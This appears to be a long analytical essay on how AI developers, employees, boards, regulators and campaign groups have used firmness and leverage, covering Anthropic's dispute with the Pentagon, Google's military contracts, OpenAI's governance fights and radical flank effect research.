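In a passage reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority argued from the timing that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused its term, not because of the company's AI safety advocacy. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet throughout 2024 and 2025 the Pentagon never acted against it, and instead gave it a contract and tried to expand the relationship. The Pentagon kept negotiating even after Amodei's January essay, and acted only when Anthropic finally refused the term. The majority dismissed Hegseth's remarks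 about "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling" as flourishes in a post mainly about a contract. An earlier order in the case, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), also named a refusal by Anthropic as the impetus.

Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history. The two restrictions had been in force for two years while the Pentagon praised Anthropic and cleared it for secret work. Anthropic had privately refused for months to drop them, and nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute. In his memo, Michael then cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The ban was announced the day after Amodei's statement, before officials had done the paperwork to justify it. Lin thought this made sense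 only as an attempt to make a public example of the company.

The government replied that it would have judged the risk the same way if Anthropic had refused silently. But it had also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract allowed. Lin pointed out that, if so, accepting the terms would not have spared Anthropic, so its refusal could not fully explain the punishment. She saw two separate efforts inside the government, a quiet negotiation that might well have ended in a deal and a public punishment for speaking out.

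The courts disagreed partly because they applied different legal tests. In California, Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the punishment. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same thing anyway, and failed. In Washington, Anthropic had to prove that its speech caused the exclusion. When officials have mixed motives, as they probably did here, courts can reach opposite results from the same emails depending on which side has the burden of proof.

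The third appeal judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented without deciding whether speech was the cause, because she thought the procurement law covers only deceptive or subversive acts. In her view, it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government dislikes. Of the four judges, one blamed publicity, two blamed the refusal and Henderson did not need to choose.

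### Was it the firmness or the publicity?

If the D.C. Circuit is right, another safety actor that refuses the same terms from the Pentagon should expect the same punishment, however discreet it is. If Lin is right, Anthropic might have kept both red lines and lost only a contract by saying less in public. Kurizaki's argument for private threats would then apply directly, because the department would have had less reason to retaliate if it could have backed down privately.

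| Period | What Anthropic was doing | What the Pentagon did |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 to summer 2025 | Campaigning publicly for AI safety, with its restrictions already in the contract | Granted clearances and an agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 to early January 2026 | Refusing in private to drop two restrictions | Kept negotiating |
| Mid-January to 25 February | Still refusing, while the dispute became public | Kept negotiating, then issued the ultimatum |
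| 26 February to 3 March | Had refused finally and in public | Imposed the ban and the designation |

Neither public advocacy nor private refusal visibly harmed Anthropic on its own. But the private refusal lasted only a few months and was not yet final, so nobody knows what would have happened if Amodei had let the deadline pass without a public statement. His statement on 26 February was both the final refusal and the most public criticism, so we can't use the timing to separate their effects.

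The ultimatum is better evidence. On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not accept the term. In the account that Lin accepted, he made no exception for a quiet refusal. This favours the D.C. Circuit's view, because Hegseth would have had to abandon his threat to let a quiet refusal go unpunished. Lin answers that Hegseth made the threat only after weeks of press coverage.

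The scale of the government's response supports Lin's view. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms normally stops buying. Fear of interference could also explain keeping Claude out of military systems that contractors run, and the D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. But neither Anthropic's refusal nor fear of interference explains why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to give up Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should not use it to write invoices. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors.

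These wider measures make more sense as a warning, and Lin noted that the likely audience was other AI companies and defence contractors. If so, the Pentagon was in the position of the chain store in Kreps and Wilson's model, which fights one rival at a loss to keep the rest away. The Pentagon depends on many suppliers who could see whether resistance worked, so it had more to lose by tolerating Anthropic's refusal as that refusal became more public.

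The refusal therefore probably lost Anthropic the contract and probably led to some form of exclusion, which the publicity turned into a government-wide ban. On this reading, the two rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the D.C. Circuit did not review the president's ban or the order to contractors, and it said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. The courts still disagree about why Hegseth called the company a supply-chain risk.

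Anthropic may not have been able to keep the talks private anyway. Unnamed people who knew about the talks were describing them to reporters, Hegseth was making pointed remarks in public, and Amodei and Michael both complained in their emails about the noise. A safety actor can't ensure that a negotiation stays private just by keeping quiet itself, because the other side can still talk.

### Lost business, lost influence and a bad precedent

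The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, began removing Claude from its systems and barred its contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Civilian agencies cut off access within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner, whose contract was worth several million dollars a year, replaced Claude with a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

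The larger loss figures are forecasts. Anthropic told Lin's court that the measures, if fully applied, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients by 50 to 100 percent, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. But Lin suspended the measures on 26 March, four weeks after they began. The government pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing, but Lin gave these little weight because her injunction was already in force by then. The designation under the procurement law remained because the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend it. By September Anthropic was saying that the designation had cost it billions. That figure comes from a party to the lawsuit, and the certain loss is much smaller.

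For a safety actor, the loss of influence may matter more than the loss of money. Anthropic's refusal stopped the Pentagon from using Claude for two purposes, but not from pursuing them. Hegseth's lawful-use rule still covers every AI contract, and he told Amodei that his other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. If today's models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, a replacement from a developer that accepts the lawful-use rule could be just as dangerous. Anthropic also lost the chance to see problems early and advise against particular uses. A defender of the refusal could fairly answer that Anthropic never had much of this influence, because it could not see how the military used Claude.

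The appeal ruling also made refusal riskier for other developers. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, a supplier can be a security risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade group, thinks the decision leaves contractors less certain about what could count as a supply-chain risk (*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026). A developer that might have refused in 2025, expecting at worst to lose a sale, now has to consider losing all its military business.

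On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case and undo this precedent, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in November, and the label remains in place for now. Morse expects the full court to agree with Anthropic because it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

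### Allies, Mythos and the share offering

Anthropic kept its two red lines and gained many allies. Fifteen outside groups filed briefs supporting it in the D.C. Circuit, while one filed in support of the government. Anthropic's supporters included retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, civil-liberties groups and its own industry's trade associations. The strength of its product doesn't easily explain this support, since theologians and former judges had no commercial interest in Claude. But many of these supporters were probably defending a company's right to refuse, or the limits of government power, rather than Anthropic's particular views on surveillance and weapons. Trade associations also have their own interest in stopping the government from blacklisting suppliers.

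Anthropic's courtesy helped it in court. When Lin rejected the idea that the company might turn to sabotage, she relied on its respectful emails and its offer to ease a change of supplier. Henderson's dissent rests partly on the company's openness. A developer that had bluffed, or threatened to cut the military off, would have given the government much better evidence. This benefit came from a reputation for honesty and reasonableness, which Anthropic would have had to build before the dispute began.

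The government's continued interest in Anthropic is harder to credit to the refusal. On 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, the company announced that it would make a new model, Mythos, available for defensive cybersecurity work. It briefed several agencies on Mythos, and on 17 April Amodei had what Anthropic described as productive talks with senior White House officials about working together. According to news reports around that time, the National Security Agency and NASA were already deploying the model. Officials evidently wanted Mythos for its capabilities, not because of Anthropic's stand. The stand did not prevent their interest, even though the administration had promised never to do business with the company again.

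The dispute did not stop Anthropic from selling shares to the public in November either. Reuters had reported in September the company's complaint that the designation had damaged its reputation ahead of the offering. Demand for Anthropic's models is probably enough to explain why investors bought. Some customers, employees or investors may have trusted the company more because it turned down a large contract, as Jordan's experiments on visible sacrifice would predict, but nobody can separate that effect from the appeal of the product. The shares might also have sold for more without the dispute.

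Anthropic could also afford to lose this customer. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company's expected revenue for 2026 was billions of dollars. A developer with an ordinary model and one large government customer could refuse the same terms and go bankrupt before the first court ruling.

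## When have employees, boards and regulators made AI developers give way?

Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon because it had a product to withhold. Employees, boards and regulators who want to restrain a developer have to find something it needs and can't easily replace. The best-documented attempts were at Google and OpenAI between 2018 and 2026.

### Google and Project Maven

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the US Defense Department build AI to analyse drone footage, in a programme called Project Maven. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". They argued from principle but also warned that the contract would damage Google's ability to compete for talent, according to an extract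 in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*. Castelino's *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (2018) reports that about a dozen people resigned and that Google then decided not to renew the contract.

Google could easily spare the dozen people who resigned. Their resignations probably mattered because they made it easier to believe that some of the other signatories would also quit, and that people Google hoped to hire would decline to join. Schelling recommended making large threats this way, by carrying out a small part first.

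Google could also comply fairly easily, because it could let the contract expire rather than break it and could write the new policy itself. The principles it wrote ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, a narrower commitment than the ban on all warfare technology that staff had requested.

Nobody else could enforce this pledge because Google had made it only to itself and the public. Google removed it from its website in February 2025. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reports that Google by then had a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud-computing contract and later supplied its Gemini models to three million Pentagon personnel.

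Google had also made another revolt harder to organise. In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a former employee who resigned over Maven said management had cracked down on internal communication, closing many mailing lists and the company's internal social network. The staff had still won a good deal. The pledge lasted more than six years, and the protest made Google wary of defence work for some of that time. But they had no way to defend the pledge once the company's interests changed.

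### The OpenAI board and its chief executive

In November 2023, OpenAI employees defeated the company's directors, who had a legal duty to put its mission first, by threatening to resign en masse. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. When it took on investors in 2019, it moved its business into a subsidiary that the nonprofit's board controlled. Most of the directors were independent and held no shares. One of them, Tasha McCauley, later testified that she had believed the organisation was "structured to resist pressure from investors", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports.

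On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) gave one reason, that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Former directors gave more detail in 2026, when they testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, a co-founder, had brought against the company. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying", and had put it in a 52-page document, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In testimony quoted by Fortune (2026), Helen Toner, another director, said the board was concerned about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. The directors therefore acted because they thought they could not supervise the company without a chief executive they trusted to inform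 them. They were not trying to stop a particular product.

The board had clear authority to dismiss Altman, but he was back within five days. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, offered to put Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman in charge of a new subsidiary. It also guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave OpenAI, and the head of Salesforce offered to match their pay, as Fortune (2023) reports. Employees then signed a letter threatening to join Altman at Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from a workforce of about 770, and the total later reached 745. Sutskever himself signed, and he testified that he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

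The board could fire Altman, but it could not take away much of what he needed to continue his work elsewhere. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had rights to its technology, except for any future *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The board also could not make the staff stay, and if Microsoft had hired them, it could have rebuilt most of OpenAI outside the nonprofit's control.

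The directors looked for an alternative of their own, discussing a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, but the merger did not happen. They also seem to have tried holding out. According to the employees' letter, as reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the board said that allowing OpenAI to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. As in Compte and Jehiel's model, looking obstinate did not help against people who could leave. The board's position presumably gave employees with offers from Microsoft another reason to accept them.

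Holding out might not have served the mission either. If most of the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued similar work there without a nonprofit board overseeing them.

The employees may have been partly bluffing. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*, relaying interviews by Business Insider, reports that many disliked the idea of working for Microsoft, which they considered slow and bureaucratic. They also stood to make money from a share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, which Altman's removal had put in doubt. A board that waited might have lost fewer people than the letter suggested, but it would have risked the company. The employees also had a real financial reason to want Altman back, whether or not they would have moved to Microsoft.

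The board had also left the company nothing to offer except a full reversal. The board might have found more support by first demanding something narrower, such as a written safety review for every release and direct access to the staff who carried it out. Altman's defenders would then have had to explain what was wrong with those conditions. But a board that doubts its chief executive's word has reason to doubt that he would keep to them.

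The settlement did include some concessions to the board's concerns. Altman and Brockman gave up their board seats, and Altman accepted an outside investigation. But he rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigators concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked their predecessors' safety experience. During 2024 the company dissolved both her team, which studied the risks of AGI, and the team working on keeping advanced systems under human control. In her account, OpenAI was already becoming more commercial, so it might have dissolved them anyway.

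### What the attorneys general could block

The failed dismissal also made investors reluctant to leave a nonprofit board in charge. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its business into a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. This company would run all of OpenAI's operations, while the nonprofit would own shares and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

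In Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), published in April, a coalition of legal experts, former employees and nonprofit groups urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to demand answers from OpenAI and stop its restructuring. They listed six safeguards that the plan put at risk, most of which Altman had described to Congress in 2023 as keeping OpenAI focused on its mission. They rejected money as a substitute, writing in a passage quoted by NBC DFW that "No sale price can compensate for loss of control." They argued that no charitable fund could do as much for OpenAI's purpose as control of a leading AI company.

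The coalition had no power to stop the plan, but the attorneys general could try to. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents the people a Delaware nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities with assets in the state. Either could have gone to court, and OpenAI could not take its plan to a more accommodating official.

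OpenAI was also in more of a hurry than Jennings. The investor SoftBank had promised it $40 billion, half of which depended on the restructuring. Jennings began her review in October 2024, hired an investment bank to analyse the deal, and took more than a year to finish. She therefore had the advantage that the more patient side has in Abreu and Gul's model.

On 5 May, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, and credited discussions with civic leaders and both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two offices. Both sides had reasons to credit the attorneys general, since Jennings could claim a success and OpenAI still needed her approval. But OpenAI had defended the opposite plan for months, and it's hard to see why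 it would have dropped that plan without the risk of a lawsuit.

OpenAI could easily accept the May plan, which removed the cap on investors' profits and gave everyone ordinary shares. Altman said the compromise worked "well enough for investors that they're happy to continue to fund us", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*. The coalition did not treat the announcement as a victory. In its reply a week later, Not For Private Gain (2025) called the plan possibly "a step in the right direction" and asked for details. The caution was sensible because a nonprofit could nominally control a company and still have little say in what it did.

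### What OpenAI conceded in October 2025

The attorneys general settled many of these details before they agreed, in late October, not to object. The nonprofit appoints the new company's directors, who may consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board. Under the agreement signed by the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission, meet regularly with his office, and give 21 days' notice before it weakens the nonprofit's rights.

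Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the outcome with the six safeguards in the critics' April letter.

| Safeguard the critics wanted to keep | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Attorneys general can enforce the directors' duty to the mission | No | Partly, through the nonprofit's remaining powers and the agreed terms |
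| A cap on investors' profits, with the rest going to the nonprofit | No | No, but the nonprofit holds 26 percent of the shares and may receive more |
| A majority of independent directors | Not required | Yes, though the company's board decides who counts as independent |
| The nonprofit governs AGI | No | No |
| A promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and to help it | No by default | Yes, in OpenAI's charter, but not in the company's binding certificate |

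The critics gained the most on safety decisions and the least on money and the ownership of AGI. They concluded that the final restructuring was still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but a substantial improvement on the original plan. They had asked for the old structure to be kept, and would presumably have preferred a court order blocking the restructuring. But the old structure was less valuable than it looked, because the board had all those powers in 2023 and still could not remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

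If the new safety committee halted an important release, employees with shares and investors expecting a return might again put pressure on the directors. But halting one model is a narrower step than removing a popular chief executive, and the attorneys general could now take the company to court if it ignored the committee. Not For Private Gain points to other weaknesses. Nearly all the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board, so they may find it hard to act against the company. Part-time directors can't check a company of thousands without their own staff. And the nonprofit gets extra shares if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which gives its directors a reason to favour speed.

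Regulators also have interests besides safety. The first term in the California agreement is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in the state, and the preamble mentions jobs and tax revenue several times. OpenAI could not choose another attorney general for this transaction, but Bonta evidently cared whether the company stayed in California, which may have given it some leverage.

Musk demanded much more than the attorneys general did. His lawyer accused them of trying to "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct" and promised to keep fighting (Bloomberg, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). At trial Musk sought $150 billion for the nonprofit and the removal of Altman and Brockman. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. His loss is poor evidence against firmness, because a more modest claim filed on the same day could have failed for the same reason.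 Musk also owned a competing AI company, so it was easy to doubt that he was acting on principle.

### Staff protests over military AI in 2026

Google's employees tried again in April 2026, two months after the government's ban on Anthropic. Google was negotiating to put Gemini on the military's classified networks. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reports that more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked Pichai to reject the deal. They argued that Google could not see how the military used its models on those networks, so it could not prevent their use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Google signed anyway and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military.

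| | Project Maven, 2018 | Classified Gemini deal, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | About 600, later about 1,000 |
| Demand | Cancel one project and ban warfare technology | Refuse all classified military work |
| Competitors | Google could not argue that everyone had agreed to the same terms | OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms |
| Internal organising | Open mailing lists and a company social network | Many channels closed, and some staff unaware of the deal |
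| Result | Google let the contract lapse | Google signed |

Both groups worked for the same company, raised similar moral objections and had members willing to criticise it openly, so the difference in results probably had little to do with how principled they were. People at Google told Nolan that layoffs and automation had weakened employees' position, since management now hopes that AI can replace some engineers. Refusing had also become riskier for Google, which could cite what had happened to Anthropic. These changes may partly explain the smaller number of signatures, because people who fear for their jobs, or have not heard of a contract, are less likely to sign a letter about it.

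The protest had little visible effect on the contract. The agreement states that Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly called it "shameful". Another DeepMind researcher hoped that staff could at least get the company to be more open about such contracts.

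OpenAI's employees had slightly more success. The company had publicly supported Anthropic's red lines before signing its own Pentagon deal. Some employees objected, at least one senior person resigned, and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologised, called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic", and said OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. The contract soon gained wording on domestic surveillance. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, seemed to give some guarantee against certain kinds of mass surveillance.

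Staff pressure doesn't fully explain the concession, because customers were leaving at the same time and the Pentagon had just lost a supplier. But Altman could satisfy his critics more easily than Pichai could. Altman could keep the customer while adding a sentence to the contract that matched a position he had already taken in public, whereas Google's employees had asked for something that would have ended the deal. OpenAI's concession may also be smaller than it looks, since the company has published only a small part of its contract and, as Bullock warned, other clauses could undermine the guarantee.

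## Do uncompromising campaigners get stronger laws, or isolate themselves and their allies?

Staff at Google and OpenAI could threaten to leave a company that needed them. Campaign groups lack that leverage over a developer, so they mostly try to persuade voters and legislators, alongside other groups with milder demands. A group known for never compromising can therefore help or hurt its allies as well as itself. Sociologists use the term *radical flank effect* for the way a movement's uncompromising wing raises or lowers support for its moderate wing.

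### Militants and moderates in the civil rights movement

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" in the 1980s. In *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, he argued that militant Black activists had made the mainstream civil rights organisations more successful. Many people at the time believed that the militants had damaged the American civil rights movement by provoking a white backlash.

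Haines ranked seven organisations from the moderate National Urban League to the radical Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee. His main evidence was the money they received from outside donors between 1952 and 1970. The moderates' outside income generally rose from 1957, while the two most radical groups' income fell after 1965. Haines also pointed to four laws that Congress passed in 1964 and 1965, including the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act. These laws granted demands that moderates had made for years. They passed when many Black Americans seemed to be giving up on gradual, legal methods, and officials who feared the radicals had a reason to settle with the moderates.

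This evidence has large gaps. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, points out that 46 percent of the income figures were estimated or missing. Haines's argument also relied on white fear of groups such as the Black Panthers, but he left those groups out of his income comparison. The Panthers can't explain the four laws, because the party began in October 1966, after all four had passed. Other militants were active before the laws passed, but so were the moderates' own lawyers and marchers, who may deserve the credit.

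### Radical tactics and radical demands

Historical records also leave it unclear whether radical tactics affect support for moderates or the other way round, because radicals sometimes turn to drastic tactics when a moderate rival is winning all the support. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, avoided this problem by inventing the groups and assigning their behaviour at random.

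In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about two animal rights groups. The first group wanted either kinder farms or an end to all human use of animals. It also either marched peacefully or blocked traffic, poured blood and entrails over meat trucks, and in some cases advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. In the second experiment, 1,656 people read about a similar pair of climate groups. The radical demand was to end all fossil fuel use within a year, and the radical tactics included throwing stones and bottles at oil workers' cars.

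| | First group used peaceful tactics | First group used radical tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the moderate animal rights group (out of 7) | 5.01 | 5.25 |
| Support for the moderate climate group (out of 100) | 69.3 | 73.2 |
| Willingness to act for the moderate climate group (out of 100) | 48.9 | 53.1 |

In both experiments, the moderates benefited from other activists' radical tactics, but the effect was small, at about 0.14 standard deviations. The moderates looked less extreme by comparison, and people identified with them more. Republicans and Democrats reacted in much the same way, and support for the wider cause did not fall.

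Radical demands, however, did not clearly increase support for the moderates in either experiment. They also reduced support for the group making them more than radical tactics reduced support for the group using them. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics lowered that support from 3.94 to 2.99 out of 7, while a radical demand lowered it from 4.46 to 2.53. Simpson and colleagues suspect that outsiders treat a group's actions as better evidence about it than its stated aims. If so, a campaign group that makes radical demands but uses moderate tactics may lose support without helping its allies.

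Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favoured a contrast between the groups, because people read about one straight after the other. In ordinary life, weeks might pass between the two, and opponents might use that time to persuade the public that both groups are the same. Another experiment, reported in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement*, found no benefit to moderates. Blocking public transport and damaging infrastructure lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax. More extreme protests caused larger drops.

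Researchers agree more that radical protest harms the radicals themselves than that it harms their cause. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes six experiments in which extreme protests made people identify less with causes ranging from animal rights to opposition to abortion. But a survey experiment by Joly found that people disliked climate protesters who obstructed others, but did not significantly change their views on the protesters' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports the same pattern from two studies, one with a politically representative sample of 511 people in the UK.

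### Real protests

In November 2022, the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, London's orbital motorway, to demand an end to new oil and gas projects. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Within two weeks, people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also identified more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and supported it more.

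The groups and the disruption were real, so this is a useful check on the laboratory results. But people were not randomly assigned to hear about the blockade, and those already becoming more interested in the climate may have both noticed Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026) say in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil’s civil disobedience* that surveys around real events support the radical flank effect only "to a very small extent".

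Berglund and colleagues studied Just Stop Oil's three-year campaign. The group got far more press coverage than Greenpeace or Friends of the Earth, but the news database Factiva most often categorised the articles as civil unrest, followed by crime and legal action, and 1,353 articles used the term "eco-zealots". The protests made new oil and gas licences a more prominent issue, which politicians then had to address, without turning the public against the government's climate targets. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive protests in March 2025, saying that it had won its demand for no new licences. By then a new government had taken office, so the result can't be credited to the protests alone, and courts had sentenced five of the activists to four or five years in prison.

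A narrow demand probably helped. The government could stop issuing licences without ending the use of oil, but ministers could not have granted a demand to "end fossil fuels within a year". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a similar case, Insulate Britain. The group made itself unpopular by blocking roads and concluded that it had failed, but home insulation became a much more prominent issue, and moderate groups working on it then won policy changes.

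The effect may also fade or depend on the audience. In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) examined whether coverage of Last Generation, which blocked roads, changed attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future. They used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 readers' comments. To allow for other influences, they compared the effect of Last Generation coverage with that of coverage of Fridays for Future itself.

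When Last Generation had been in the news over the previous 30 days, both left- and right-leaning outlets covered Fridays for Future more favourably. Readers' comments also became more favourable in left-leaning outlets, but became more hostile in right-leaning ones. The gains did not last over longer periods. A moderate group may therefore have only a few weeks to benefit from another group's protest, and may lose support among conservatives in the meantime.

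### AI's uncompromising groups

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley wants to stop the race to build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human abilities. PauseAI, an international campaign group, wants to halt development of the most advanced systems. Both make radical demands, but their tactics are mild. MIRI's leaders write books and meet politicians, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI is more confrontational, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices.

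Judging by the experiments of Simpson and colleagues, MIRI and PauseAI probably do little to make moderate AI groups more popular with the public. They could still help those groups with legislators, whom the experiments did not study. After hearing a demand to shut down the industry, a senator's staff may find a request for audits easy to grant. Haines thought officials reacted this way in the 1960s.

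In 2025, a handful of activists in the San Francisco Bay Area, Britain and India went on hunger strike against the development of superintelligence. Michaël Trazzi, who fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind's London offices, told Transformer that a one-day protest puts no pressure on a company and activists had to come every day and be annoying. The strikers addressed the developers directly instead of asking governments to act, and the developers kept building. A hunger strike shows great resolve, but the developer loses only some goodwill and faces real pressure only if customers, staff or officials respond.

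The strikers harmed only themselves, but in November 2025 OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown after an alleged threat by an activist whom reports described as a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI condemned violence. In April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man police arrested had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack "unequivocally".

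Simpson and colleagues' findings suggest that a moderate group does well to distance itself from radicals quickly, because the benefit depends on people seeing the difference. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, did this in 2025 when clips emerged of John Sherman, its new head of public engagement, saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. It parted with him about two weeks after hiring him. Sherman said he regretted the language.

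Small groups that outsiders can barely tell apart find it harder to distance themselves from each other. PauseAI and PauseAI US have different leaders and methods. But a commenter on *existential ai safety needs an effective social movement*, an essay about PauseAI, argued that what either group does will affect the other's reputation, however often they explain that they are separate. The writer Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement will expose even sober research organisations to "association with perceived crackpot protesters". The experiments suggest that this does not have to happen, but they tested groups with different names and no shared members or donors.

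### The case for speaking bluntly

Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thinks moderation has done more damage. His *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) argues that people who fear human extinction should say so plainly, especially if they work on policy. He describes a dinner at which the boldest thing other guests would tell an elected official was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years.

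Soares claims that people notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief and treat the belief as shameful, and that they become suspicious when a proposal doesn't match the danger. A politician who is told that AI could kill everyone, and is then asked for annual reports, may decide that the true aim is something else, such as protecting large companies from competition.

As evidence, Soares cites the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. They asked about seven national security professionals to endorse it. Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, and one had no time. This is better than one would expect for such an alarming book, though praising a book doesn't commit anyone to vote for a law. However, most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment, and members of Congress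 who praised the book privately would not do so in public.

Soares defends only one kind of firmness, the refusal to keep quiet. He says a campaigner can speak politely, accept that a senator disagrees, and work with the senator where their interests overlap. A campaigner can therefore follow his advice and still accept a weak bill, provided they say it is weak.

One commenter objected to treating extinction as an obvious danger in front of people who don't find it obvious. Listeners may feel that the speaker is an ideologue or thinks they are stupid, and keep their real objections to themselves. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to feign certainty. The two disagree less than their exchange suggests, because a speaker can say "I think this will probably kill us" and then ask what the other person thinks.

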